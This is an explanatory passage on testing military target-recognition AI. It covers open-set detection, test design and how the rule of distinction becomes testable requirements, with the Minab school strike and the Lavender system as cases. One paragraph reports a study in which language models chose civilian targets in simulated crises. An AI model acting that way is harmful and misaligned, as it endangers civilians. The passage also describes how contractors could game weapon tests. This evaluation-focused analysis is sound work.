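If a combine harvester gets raw scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0, the confidence in "tank" is 0.92. That is above the drone's threshold of 0.80, so the drone reports a tank. The model has no output for "combine harvester" or "none of these".

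The 0.92 may be reasonable as a comparison, since a harvester arguably looks more like a tank than like a bus. But the formula only compares the known classes with each other and doesn't measure whether the object belongs to any of them.

Developers can add a fifth class, "other", and train the model on assorted objects with that label, or have the model reject any input it classifies with low confidence. Boult et al. argue in *Learning and the Unknown* that neither is enough, because a model can assign high confidence to unknown objects. The Air Force's overconfident missile detector had the same weakness.

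When some vehicle types had no training images at a steep angle, Shaya's radar networks also misidentified them without indicating doubt. They identified the other types correctly 69% of the time at that angle, so a user would have had little reason to distrust the networks.

### Open-set recognition and open-space risk

Most tests of classifiers are "closed set", meaning that every class in the test was also in the training data. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, in which the test includes classes that were absent from training and the system must either assign a known class or label the input "unknown".

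They also defined a measure of how far a classifier overreaches. "Open space" is the region far from any training example, where a developer has no good basis for assigning a label. For the class "tank":

open-space risk = open space labelled "tank" / all space labelled "tank"

A hypothetical recogniser classifies vehicles by length alone. Its training tanks measure 6 to 10 metres and its training cars are shorter, so it learns the rule "longer than 6 metres means tank". If lengths up to 50 metres are considered, the rule labels a 44-metre range as "tank". The open-space risk, the share of that range containing no training tanks, is 40/44, or 91%. Because the training data included no vehicles longer than 10 metres, the rule has no upper limit and labels an 18-metre lorry as a tank.

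Scheirer and colleagues addressed this by adding a second boundary. If the recogniser accepts only lengths from 6 to 11 metres, the risk falls to 20% and it no longer classifies the lorry as a tank, but it still misclassifies a nine-metre harvester. Limiting open space therefore protects objects unlike tanks much better than objects that resemble them.

### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

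Developers often leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that gives each object a familiarity score and rejects objects that score too low. The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest confidence as the score, so it would accept the harvester, which scores 0.92.

The energy score uses the raw scores instead:

energy score = log(sum of e^(score) over all classes)

(Many papers put a minus sign in front, so that low energy means a familiar input.) The invented example below shows what information the confidence formula loses.

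| Object | Raw scores (tank, truck, bus, car) | Confidence in "tank" | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tank | 10, 7, 6, 6 | 0.92 | 10.08 |
| Combine harvester | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 0.92 | 4.08 |

The confidences match because they depend only on the differences between the raw scores. If familiar objects tend to get higher raw scores, as in this example, an energy threshold of 7 would reject the harvester and keep the tank.

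Other detectors compare a new object with the training images. A network reduces each image to a list of numbers, called features, just before it calculates the raw scores. The developers store the features of the training images, and the detector rejects a new object if its features are too far from those of, say, the tenth-nearest training image.

All three methods have trouble with look-alikes. *CORE* (2026) points out that detectors based on raw scores can't catch unknown objects that produce confident scores. It also reports that the performance of feature-based detectors varies most with network design. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the more basic objection that these detectors check whether an object's features are unusual or its classification is unconfident, not whether it belongs to a new class, so some errors will remain however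 well developers tune them. A network trained only to separate tanks from trucks, buses and cars doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a tank from a harvester, so a harvester's features may resemble a tank's.

### How testers score a detector

Testers usually score a detector in three steps:

1. Run it on known objects that were not used in training, and set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of them.
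2. Run it on unknown objects with the same threshold.
3. Report the share of unknown objects that it accepts.

If the detector accepts 124 of 200 unknown vehicles, the result is 62%, and lower is better. Researchers call this figure FPR95. They often also report the AUROC, which covers all thresholds and is the chance that a randomly chosen known object gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains, a perfect detector gets the maximum, which is 1 on the scale used here, and guessing gets half of that.

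How well a detector rejects unknown objects depends heavily on how closely they resemble the known classes. *TINS* (2026) tested a detector on ordinary photographs, with 1,000 known classes. The detector accepted as known 62% of the images in one set of look-alikes and 54% in another, but only 0.2% in a set of dissimilar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detectors across 56 models and found that they generally did worst on the unknowns most similar to the known classes. Which detector worked best also depended on the model, so a buyer has to test the detector with the exact model it will be used with.

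### Tests on radar images

Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), two of whom work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, studied the problem on radar images of military vehicles in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*. They trained 25 networks on ten target types and three types of "confuser" (a vehicle that a recogniser should reject), using simulated images and 250 real ones. They then tested the networks on real images that included types of confuser absent from training. Training pushed the networks' features towards large values for targets and towards zero for confusers, so the size of the features served as the familiarity score.

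The networks' averaged answers were right for 92% of targets when no confusers were present. When the networks also had to reject confusers, overall accuracy fell to 74% despite the AUROC of 0.95, largely because they named many confusers as one of two target types. The researchers chose the threshold by comparing how often it rejected confusers with how often it rejected targets. An army can't make that comparison for vehicles it has never seen.

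The results depended heavily on the real images. With simulated images alone, the AUROC was 0.80 and accuracy on targets was 35%. An army that hopes to fill gaps in its data with rendered images of enemy vehicles will probably need some real images too.

An earlier radar study, *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), trained classifiers on seven of MSTAR's ten vehicle types, with up to 25 images of each, and treated the other three as unknown. The table gives the AUROC with 25 images per type. "Outlier images" are extra training examples of things the classifier should not recognise.

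| Unknown input | Without outlier images | With outlier images |
|---|---|---|
| The three other vehicle types | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Random noise | 0.21 | 0.995 |

Without outlier images, the detector scored noise as more familiar than a known vehicle about four times out of five. Outlier images almost eliminated this error but hardly helped with the real vehicles, which a weapon is most likely to encounter.

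The same study found that known vehicles in changed conditions scored about as low as unknown vehicles. A threshold strict enough to reject most of the unknown types would also have rejected most of the known vehicles in new conditions, while a looser one would have accepted many unknown types. The same trade-off applies to the drone, which should recognise a T-72 under snow but reject a harvester.

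### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no learning method trained only on images of known classes, however many, is guaranteed to get close to the best possible detector whatever the unknown classes turn out to be. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends their 2022 conference paper.

Training data can't always show whether a detector should accept an image, because a target type missing from the data can look the same as one that is present. Suppose 10% of tank images, mostly distant ones, look exactly like images of a howitzer that is absent from the training data. A detector that accepts such images will also accept those howitzers, and one that rejects them will miss 10% of the tanks. Accepting them causes fewer mistakes than rejecting them if howitzers are rare, but more if howitzers are common. The training data can't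 show how common they are because it doesn't include any.

Detection can fail even when known and unknown classes do not overlap, because any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and an image that falls in a gap could belong to either a known or an unknown class. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can still fail even if the method can use any rule and the number of training images is not limited in advance.

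They also showed that detection is possible if every unknown image lies at least a fixed distance from every known one. A method can then accept any image closer than that to a training image and reject the rest. With enough training images, it will wrongly reject very few known objects. Fang and colleagues also found that detection can succeed when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both class and style.

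The theorems therefore rule out a detector that works for every possible unknown, but not one that reliably rejects boats and aircraft. They don't give an error rate for any real detector or show how different a harvester looks from a tank in an army's own images.

### Testing with held-out classes

To test how a recogniser handles unknown classes, researchers usually leave some classes out of the training data and use them as the unknowns. In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) did this with a US Army set of infrared images of 11 vehicle classes. They compared their detector with three earlier ones on three different splits of the classes into known and unknown. The figures are AUROCs.

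| Known classes | Unknown classes | New detector | Good Classifier | CAC | ARPL + CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military | Pickup, SUV, T-72, ZSU-23 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Tracked | Wheeled | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Wheeled | Tracked | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The choice of which classes to treat as unknown changed both the scores and the ranking of the methods. Good Classifier, which relies on a well-trained classifier's own outputs, was clearly better than CAC when tracked vehicles were unknown and worse when wheeled vehicles were. A contractor could make either method look better by reporting only one of these results. A classifier that was more accurate on known vehicles wasn't necessarily better at detecting unknown ones. On the first split, a different network raised the new method's accuracy on known vehicles from 82.9% to 83.8% but cut its AUROC from 0.90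 to 0.82.

The test was also much less open than a road. Scheirer and colleagues measure this with a formula:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

The first split has an openness of 12%, with seven classes in training, 11 in the test and seven to identify. If the same recogniser were given 100 unknown vehicle types instead of four, openness would be 65%.

Civilian vehicles that look like military ones are the hard case for the drone. Bulldozers and some harvesters have tracks, and armies use many of the same trucks and pickups as civilians. A pickup's shape also can't settle whether the people in it are civilians, which is a legal question. The infrared test included a pickup and an SUV among its unknowns, but the results combine them with the tank and the anti-aircraft gun in the same group and so don't show how well the detector rejected civilian vehicles.

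An average acceptance rate can hide this weakness. Suppose a drone's detector accepts 62% of look-alikes and 0.2% of dissimilar objects, the rates *TINS* reports for its detector on photographs. A test with 90 dissimilar objects and 10 look-alikes would give an acceptance rate of about 6%. Reversing the proportions would raise it to about 56%. A test team should therefore report the rate for each group separately.

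The team should also film the unknown vehicles with the same camera, on the same flights, as the known ones. Otherwise the detector may be responding to the camera or the background, which is another kind of shortcut. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes this approach with photographs, drawing its unknowns from the same collection as its known classes and including close pairs such as diesel and electric locomotives.

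The sample size here is the number of vehicle types, not the number of images. If the team tries ten unfamiliar types, chosen at random, and the drone rejects all ten, the team can use the calculation for error-free passes to conclude with 95% confidence only that the drone would accept no more than 26% of such types. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 types, all rejected, and few ranges have that many available.

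Another drawback of removing classes and retraining is that the team tests a different model from the one in the weapon. To test the actual model, the team has to keep some vehicle types secret from the contractor from the start. Once the contractor learns of a secret type and adds it to the training data, it is no longer unknown to the model, so the team will keep needing new ones.

### Estimating how many vehicles will be new

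A held-out test estimates how often the drone mishandles unfamiliar vehicles, but not how often it will meet them. Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good devised a simple way to estimate that. Suppose observers record 400 vehicles on a road, and 12 of them are of types that appear only once on the list. Then:

chance that the next vehicle is of an unseen type ≈ 12/400 = 3%

If we take one vehicle at random off the list of 400, there is a 3% chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 399, because only 12 of the vehicles are the sole example of their type. The chance that the next vehicle on the road is of a type not on the list is about the same.

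Even if the developers train the model on every type on the list, about 300 of the next 10,000 vehicles will be of types missing from the training data. If the drone misclassifies 20% of those as tanks, it will make about 60 mistakes that tests on familiar types could not have predicted. The 1% limit allows about 100 mistakes across all 10,000 vehicles.

The estimate is rough, since chance could plausibly have made the count 6 or 18 instead of 12, which would give 1.5% or 4.5%. It also depends on how finely the observers divide vehicles into types, and on the 400 vehicles being a random sample of the traffic the drone will meet. A list from July may contain few of the vehicles used in the October harvest, and a list from before a war won't include vehicles the enemy builds during it.

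### Improvised armour in Ukraine

Russian tanks in Ukraine are a well-documented example of vehicles changing during a war. In late 2021, shortly before the full-scale invasion, crews began fitting metal cages over turrets to protect against attack from above. In spring 2024 some tanks appeared under large metal sheds that covered the turret and most of the hull. Soldiers called them turtle tanks. Crews later added nets, chains and protruding lengths of steel cable.

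Crews of "turtle tanks" built shed-like armour over their vehicles mainly to stop drones' warheads, but the armour also hides many of the features that a recogniser could learn from older photographs. From above, a turtle tank may look more like a farm building than a T-72. Photographs confirm that the armour exists, but they can't establish how often any particular recogniser misses a tank fitted with it.

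A turtle tank is still a tank under its shed-like armour, so it is a new variant and the correct label is unchanged. A detector of unfamiliar inputs cannot directly determine this. If it works as designed, it may well reject the turtle tank as unfamiliar, just as it rejects a harvester. Developers can retrain the model once they have enough images, but crews can alter the armour again with a welding torch.

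### What a requirement could demand

"The drone must reject all unknown objects" sounds safe, but nobody can list all unknown objects, and Fang and colleagues' proof rules out any guarantee that covers every possible one. The Department of Defense guidebook wants test teams to make sure that a requirement is testable in principle and that a workable test programme could evaluate it. A requirement that meets both conditions might read:

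- The drone must recognise at least 90% of known tanks after any rejections.
- It must reject at least 95% of vehicles in each of three groups: farm machinery, construction machinery and civilian lorries. The test team chooses the types and keeps them out of the training data.
- It must not attack an object that it has rejected.

The fictional drone recognised 92% of tanks. If its new detector rejects 5% of those, the rate falls to 87.4% and the drone fails. Without the words "after any rejections", a contractor could make the drone appear to pass by reporting the recognition rate with the detector switched off and the rejection rate with it switched on.

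The invented figures below show the drawback of stricter rejection. They assume an area with 100 tanks, 20 of which have new improvised armour, and 30 civilian vehicles of unfamiliar types that resemble tanks.

| Rejection | Ordinary tanks named (of 80) | Tanks with new armour named (of 20) | Unfamiliar civilian vehicles named as tanks (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 12 | 15 |
| Moderate | 70 | 6 | 9 |
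| Strict | 60 | 1 | 3 |

Strict rejection spares 12 civilian vehicles, but the drone finds 25 fewer tanks. It also gives the enemy a reason to change the tanks' appearance. If all 100 tanks had the new armour, the drone would find about five with strict rejection and about 60 without rejection. A commander whose troops are under attack by those tanks could reasonably object to the strict setting.

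Rejecting a real tank is much less of a problem when the drone works with an operator, because the drone can mark the object "unfamiliar" on a screen and let the operator decide. In the mode without that check, the drone could circle for a second view or report the position to another unit. There is a strong reason to make "do not attack" the default for rejected objects in this mode, because either step could recover some of the missed tanks, while nobody can reverse an attack on a harvester.

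The threshold will also need to be adjusted over time. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) notes that a fixed threshold for radar targets becomes less accurate as more new kinds of target appear. A drone that meets all three requirements will still accept some unfamiliar vehicles, so an army may have to keep it away from places where look-alikes are common, such as farmland at harvest time.

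## Turning the rule of distinction into test requirements

If a drone mistakes a combine harvester for a tank and attacks it, the test team counts one false identification. A lawyer would ask instead whether the attack was lawful. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and it applies to the people who plan and order attacks. Test requirements can approximate some parts of this rule, but other parts depend on facts that cameras don't record.

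### The rule and the presumption of civilian status

The main legal text for the rule of distinction is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only military objectives. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who doesn't belong to the armed forces or to certain other fighting groups. Under article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The same article bans attacks with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military objective.

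Article 52 sets a two-part test for whether an object is a military objective. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank usually passes the first part by its nature, while a house passes only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for military purposes.

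When in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school, home or place of worship has no military use. Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Article 41 protects enemies who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape.

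States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only to substantial doubt. The United States never ratified the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon has instructed commanders in its law of war manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### What a legal reviewer needs from testers

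Article 36 obliges a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It prescribes no method, and no international body checks the results. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) reports that the United States has reviewed weapons in this way since 1974 as a matter of policy. It distinguishes this legal review from the senior approvals under Directive 3000.09 and from testing. All three rely on much the same evidence.

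A reviewer can learn most of what matters about a rifle bullet from its design and a few firing tests. "The drone named 0.7% of civilian vehicles as tanks" is much less useful. The reviewer would also need to know:

- how high the true rate could plausibly be (about 1.3% for the drone's 1,000 passes)
- which vehicles it got wrong, and in what conditions
- what it does when its confidence is low
- where, and against what, the army means to use it
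- whether the weights have changed since the test

The last item causes the most trouble. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a model can take longer than developing its successor. If the review begins only when a weapon is ready to deploy, the buyer falls behind, and if the reviewers find a defect, the developer must rework every later version that shares it. Wood and Hamilton propose that armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to give advice on request. This could catch a bad requirement early, though a company might not ask for advice it expected to dislike.

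Systems that keep learning in use are even harder to test. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such systems almost certainly can't undergo the testing that would make fielding them permissible.

### Object types and protected signs

Recognising a type of object is the easiest part of distinction to measure. The test team can park tanks, buses and harvesters on a range and count the system's mistakes. The legal question is slightly different, because destroying a tank displayed outside a museum would probably bring no military advantage.

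A requirement to recognise protected signs has to specify the sensor and the smallest sign that counts. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal have simple shapes, and the team can paint them on vehicles, but the sensor may not show them clearly. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres when the drone is 1,000 metres away, a one-metre cross is ten pixels wide at that distance and about three pixels wide at 3,000 metres. A thermal camera may not show the cross at all, since red and white paint on the same door have nearly the same temperature.

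Even if a drone recognized every protective sign, that wouldn't be enough to determine whether a vehicle is protected. An unmarked ambulance is still protected, and any ambulance can lose its protection if it carries ammunition to the front. An enemy could also paint red crosses on its tanks. This would be a war crime if it led to deaths, but the drone would hold fire anyway.

### What a building is used for

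Suppose an army moves out of a barracks and a school moves in. The building changes from a military objective to a civilian object, but overhead images from before and after could be nearly identical because the walls and roof are the same. Testers can measure whether a model recognises a building of that shape, but to label its use they need someone who knows what was happening inside on the day the image was taken.

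Something close to this reportedly went wrong in the Iranian town of Minab. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school there. The strike killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) noted within days that the school stands on the inner border of a Revolutionary Guard site.

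The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the mission found no evidence of military use of the school. The mission concluded that the United States had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. In the mission's view, failing to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was still a military objective was reckless, which is worse than negligent.

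The American findings are known only through the press. Arab News' *UN demands ‘justice’ after Iran school strike* relays a New York Times story that a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to a targeting mistake. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarises further details from officials, which US media reported in September. The military had classed the location as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but they recorded it in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. This explanation doesn't fit neatly with the UN's account of a commander at the site, although both could be true.

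The role of AI is much less clear. Investigators reportedly found that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on the Maven targeting software, and that some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final decision, but this isn't a finding.

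It is not publicly known whether a learned model selected the building or the software passed on an old database entry, whether a language model was used, or what the people who approved the strike saw. Headlines such as Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) overstate AI's role, since the article itself also lists old intelligence and staff cuts. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In mid-October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

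If the press accounts are right, a perfect image recogniser might not have helped, because the error was in the record of the building's use. A much simpler requirement might have helped: "The software must flag every target whose use nobody has confirmed from imagery less than 30 days old." Testers could check that with a list of dates. Central Command staff apparently assumed that the software did something like this, while its maker assumed that somebody else would. Writing the requirement down would probably have exposed the disagreement. The requirement still wouldn't settle the legal question, because a recent image can leave a building's use in doubt.

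### A person's status, and the Lavender system

Whether a person carries a weapon does not reliably show whether they are a lawful target. Suppose 30 armed fighters and 60 armed civilians, such as farmers and shop guards, live in one district. A model that detects rifles perfectly would score 100% on its test, but two-thirds of the 90 people it reported would be civilians. It would also miss an unarmed fighter operating a radio, who may be a lawful target. A civilian may be a lawful target while taking a direct part in the fighting, and that status can change within a day.

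Membership of an armed group doesn't show in an image either. Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine, described an Israeli system that estimated it from other data. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender scored most people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. It had learned from data on known members and used features such as sharing a chat group with a militant or changing phones often. It reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war that began in October 2023.

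According to these sources, army staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed units to use Lavender's lists widely. After that, officers reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli army denied this account, saying it didn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could lawfully attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Neither the sample nor the labels are public, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure.

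Taken at face value, the figure is the share of marked people who were members, and it doesn't measure how many members the system missed. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. If the sample was 300 names, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 86% to 93%, which would mean between about 2,600 and 5,200 mistakes. The figure would also apply only to the score threshold in force when staff took the sample. One officer said the number of names depended on where the army set that threshold.

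The labels are a bigger problem than the sample size. Ground truth for membership could come from captured personnel or pay lists, questioning of prisoners, or the group's own death notices. But pay lists include cooks and clerks, prisoners are a skewed sample, and a group may claim dead civilians as members or hide dead fighters. If the checkers instead consulted the same phone records and files that were used to produce the scores, they could have repeated the system's errors, as with the mislabelled bulldozers.

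Lawyers also disagree about which members of an armed group an army may attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in 2009 that only members with a continuous combat function count as fighters. The United States takes a broader view. One of Abraham's sources complained that Lavender's developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained the system partly on data about civil defence workers.

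Suppose Lavender flagged 300 people in a sample, of whom 270 belong to the group, and 60 of those members do only administrative work. Lavender would be correct for 90% of the sample if membership is the standard, and for 70% under the ICRC's reading. Better data couldn't resolve that difference, so somebody has to choose the legal definition before anyone labels the names.

### Recognising surrender and wounds

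There is no fixed list of ways to surrender. Soldiers wave something white, raise their hands or drop their weapons, and a tank crew may turn its turret backwards or climb out. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an unarmed US Navy drone that was directing a battleship's guns. The surrender worked because a person watching the video understood what they meant.

A test team could hire actors to stage 299 surrenders in front of the drone. If the drone recognised them all, the 3/n rule would suggest that it misses at most 1% of similar surrenders. But frightened people in smoke may behave differently from the actors, and some enemies pretend to surrender. A raised hand about 10 centimetres wide would fill one pixel at 1,000 metres, so the drone might also have to fly much closer to see it. Wounded soldiers are even harder to recognise, because a soldier who lies still may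 be unconscious or taking aim.

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded that failure to recognise surrender needn't rule out a weapon if its targets have little time to surrender between launch and impact. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either. He was far more doubtful about weapons with a long delay between release and impact. On this view, a drone that dives within 15 seconds of an operator's decision is easier to defend than the same drone if it circles for 40 minutes and then chooses a tank itself.

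### Sample requirements for the drone

The thresholds below are invented, as are the conditions that would accompany them.

| Legal question | Requirement a team could test | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object a military objective? | Name at most 1% of civilian vehicles as tanks, in each of several groups, including buses and ambulances | A museum's tank counts as a correct answer |
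| Does it have a protected sign? | Hold fire on at least 99% of vehicles with a red cross, crescent or crystal at least 12 pixels wide | Unmarked ambulances are protected too |
| Does anyone use the building for military purposes? | Never select a building as a target | A tank may be parked beside an occupied house |
| Is the person a lawful target? | Never select a person, and hold fire in at least 95% of passes with someone visible within 30 metres of the tank | Spares some lawful targets, and misses people indoors |
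| Has the crew surrendered? | Break off the attack in at least 95% of staged surrenders, up to three seconds before impact | Real crews may use signals that no actor tried |

The requirements about buildings and people replace a legal judgement with a cautious rule, much as "detect obstacles" can replace "detect pedestrians" in a car. Testers can then check most of the rule, but the drone becomes less useful. An enemy who learns about the 30 metres may also put a civilian next to every tank, which would be unlawful but might well stop the drone from attacking.

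### The case for writing legal requirements, and the case against

In *New Capabilities in Warfare* (2012), Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson argued that lawyers, engineers and operators should work on weapons reviews together. Engineers need to know the legal rules while they can still change the design, and lawyers need to understand how the weapon will work in practice. In *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders argued that if an autonomous weapon takes over targeting functions from people, the review should assess how it performs those functions against the law of targeting, and reviewers should revisit the review as the weapon changes.

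There is a strong practical case for turning the rule of distinction into test requirements. A contractor can design a weapon to pass an ambulance test more easily than to "comply with article 52", and a failed test gives a reviewer a reason to refuse the weapon. Even imperfect requirements expose gaps that a general promise of legality would hide.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) measured how often language models chose civilian targets when recommending military action. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, acted for countries in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets, in 16.7% to 66.7% of simulations. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These are old models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but a buyer could use the measure to reject a model or compare two.

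The measure is narrower than the rule of distinction because it depends on knowing which targets are civilian, whereas the people who approved the Minab strike had to find that out. Drinkall doesn't claim to score the models against objectively correct decisions, because a conflict rarely has a single right answer.

The ICRC raised a more basic objection in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, arguing that people must make the judgements the law requires and can't hand them to a machine. It called for banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for limiting the rest, including by restricting their targets to objects that are military by nature. Sparrow's examples support part of this position, since the meaning of a gesture depends on circumstances that a requirement's author may not foresee.

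These arguments are partly about different weapons. The ambulance test is worth having for a tank-hunting drone even if the ICRC is right about weapons that target people. But an army could wrongly treat passing the five measurable requirements as proof of legality, when each leaves out part of the rule. A reviewer could guard against this by requiring a written account of each gap and naming the person who has to deal with it before an attack.

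### Does the law imply an error rate?

The 95% surrender requirement is uncomfortable because article 41 does not permit an army to attack one surrendering crew in 20. The 1% limit for civilian vehicles has no basis in the protocol either.

States have agreed on numerical failure limits for other weapons. Under 1996 treaty rules on landmines, no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Target recognition has no similar figure, perhaps because distinction has no numerical limit, or perhaps only because states weren't considering learned recognisers when they codified the rule in 1977.

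The ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective seems to imply some limit on error rates. In 2007 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić over rocket attacks on Zagreb. The judges found that the rockets, fired from near their maximum range, were too inaccurate to hit specific targets. A recogniser that chose civilian vehicles half the time would be hard to distinguish from such a rocket. A reviewer who approves a drone with a 0.7% error rate has accepted that rate, even if nobody records it.

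Courts usually judge one attack at a time. In its 2003 judgment of Stanislav Galić, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, in the circumstances and with the information available, that the target was a combatant. A low average error rate wouldn't excuse a commander who had good reason to doubt a particular report.

Judges may also reject a number that lacks a rationale. In the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, they treated shells that landed within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at it, and those that landed further away as evidence of unlawful attack. In 2012 the appeal judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard because the trial judges hadn't explained where it came from. (They split three to two on whether to acquit him.)

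The false identification rate is probably the wrong number for a legal limit. With that rate held at 1%, the share of the fictional drone's reports that were correct fell from 90% in light traffic to 8% in heavy traffic, so a commander would have far more reason to doubt a report near a town. A limit on the chance that a report is correct in a given place would be closer to the law, but the army would need a current estimate of the traffic there to apply it.

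Somebody would still have to decide whether 90% leaves too much doubt. States could agree on a figure by treaty, but that would take years. A defence ministry could set one during its article 36 review, and a commander could tighten it for a particular area. The ministry is best placed to set the minimum, since a contractor has an interest in a loose limit and a commander under fire may be tempted by one. The ministry should publish its reasons even if it keeps the figure secret.

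Test results can also change what a commander may reasonably believe. If a test report shows that a drone mistakes harvesters for tanks, an officer who has read it and sends the drone over farmland at harvest time can hardly claim that an attack on a harvester was an honest mistake.

### Is human performance the right standard?

A popular alternative to a fixed number is to require the drone to do at least as well as soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually respect the laws of war better than people do, because people get angry and frightened. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, it seems perverse to forbid it for being imperfect.

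The comparison is easy to get wrong because people can refuse to guess when in doubt, and the presumption of civilian status requires an attacker to act on that doubt. The invented figures below compare human crews with the drone on 1,000 civilian vehicles. The drone's "first guess" requires a confidence of at least 0.50, but it attacks only at 0.80 or above.

| | Human crews | Drone |
|---|---|---|
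| First guess is "tank" | 20 | 31 |
| Unsure, so hold fire | 15 | 24 |
| Attack | 5 | 7 |

A contractor could compare the drone's 7 reports with the crews' 20 first guesses and claim that the drone was almost three times as good, even though the crews did better on attacks. A fair trial would let both the drone and the crews hold fire, give them the same time and sensors, and also count the real tanks that each did not attack.

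Matching soldiers' performance may still be too low a standard. Article 57 requires armies to do everything feasible, and what is feasible changes with technology. If the same drone with an attentive operator would attack only two civilian vehicles, an army that had the operator available would struggle to justify seven attacks without one, even if its old tank crews had attacked eight. In other situations the standard may be too high, because armies lawfully use artillery that can't recognise anything.

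A good score would not answer the ICRC's objection, which is to who makes the judgement. No test can settle that, but a test can show whether a human check has any effect. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The drone's test team could mix known civilian vehicles into the reports that operators receive, at the pace they would face in combat, and count how many vehicles the operators reject. The check is very valuable if operators reject five of the seven, but if they approve all seven, it does not reduce the number of civilian vehicles the drone attacks.

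## Turning the rule of proportionality into test requirements

Even if operators caught every misidentified vehicle and the drone attacked only tanks, it could still kill civilians nearby. The law of war's rule of proportionality allows an attack on a military objective to cause some civilian harm, as long as that harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects.

### What the rule asks of an attacker

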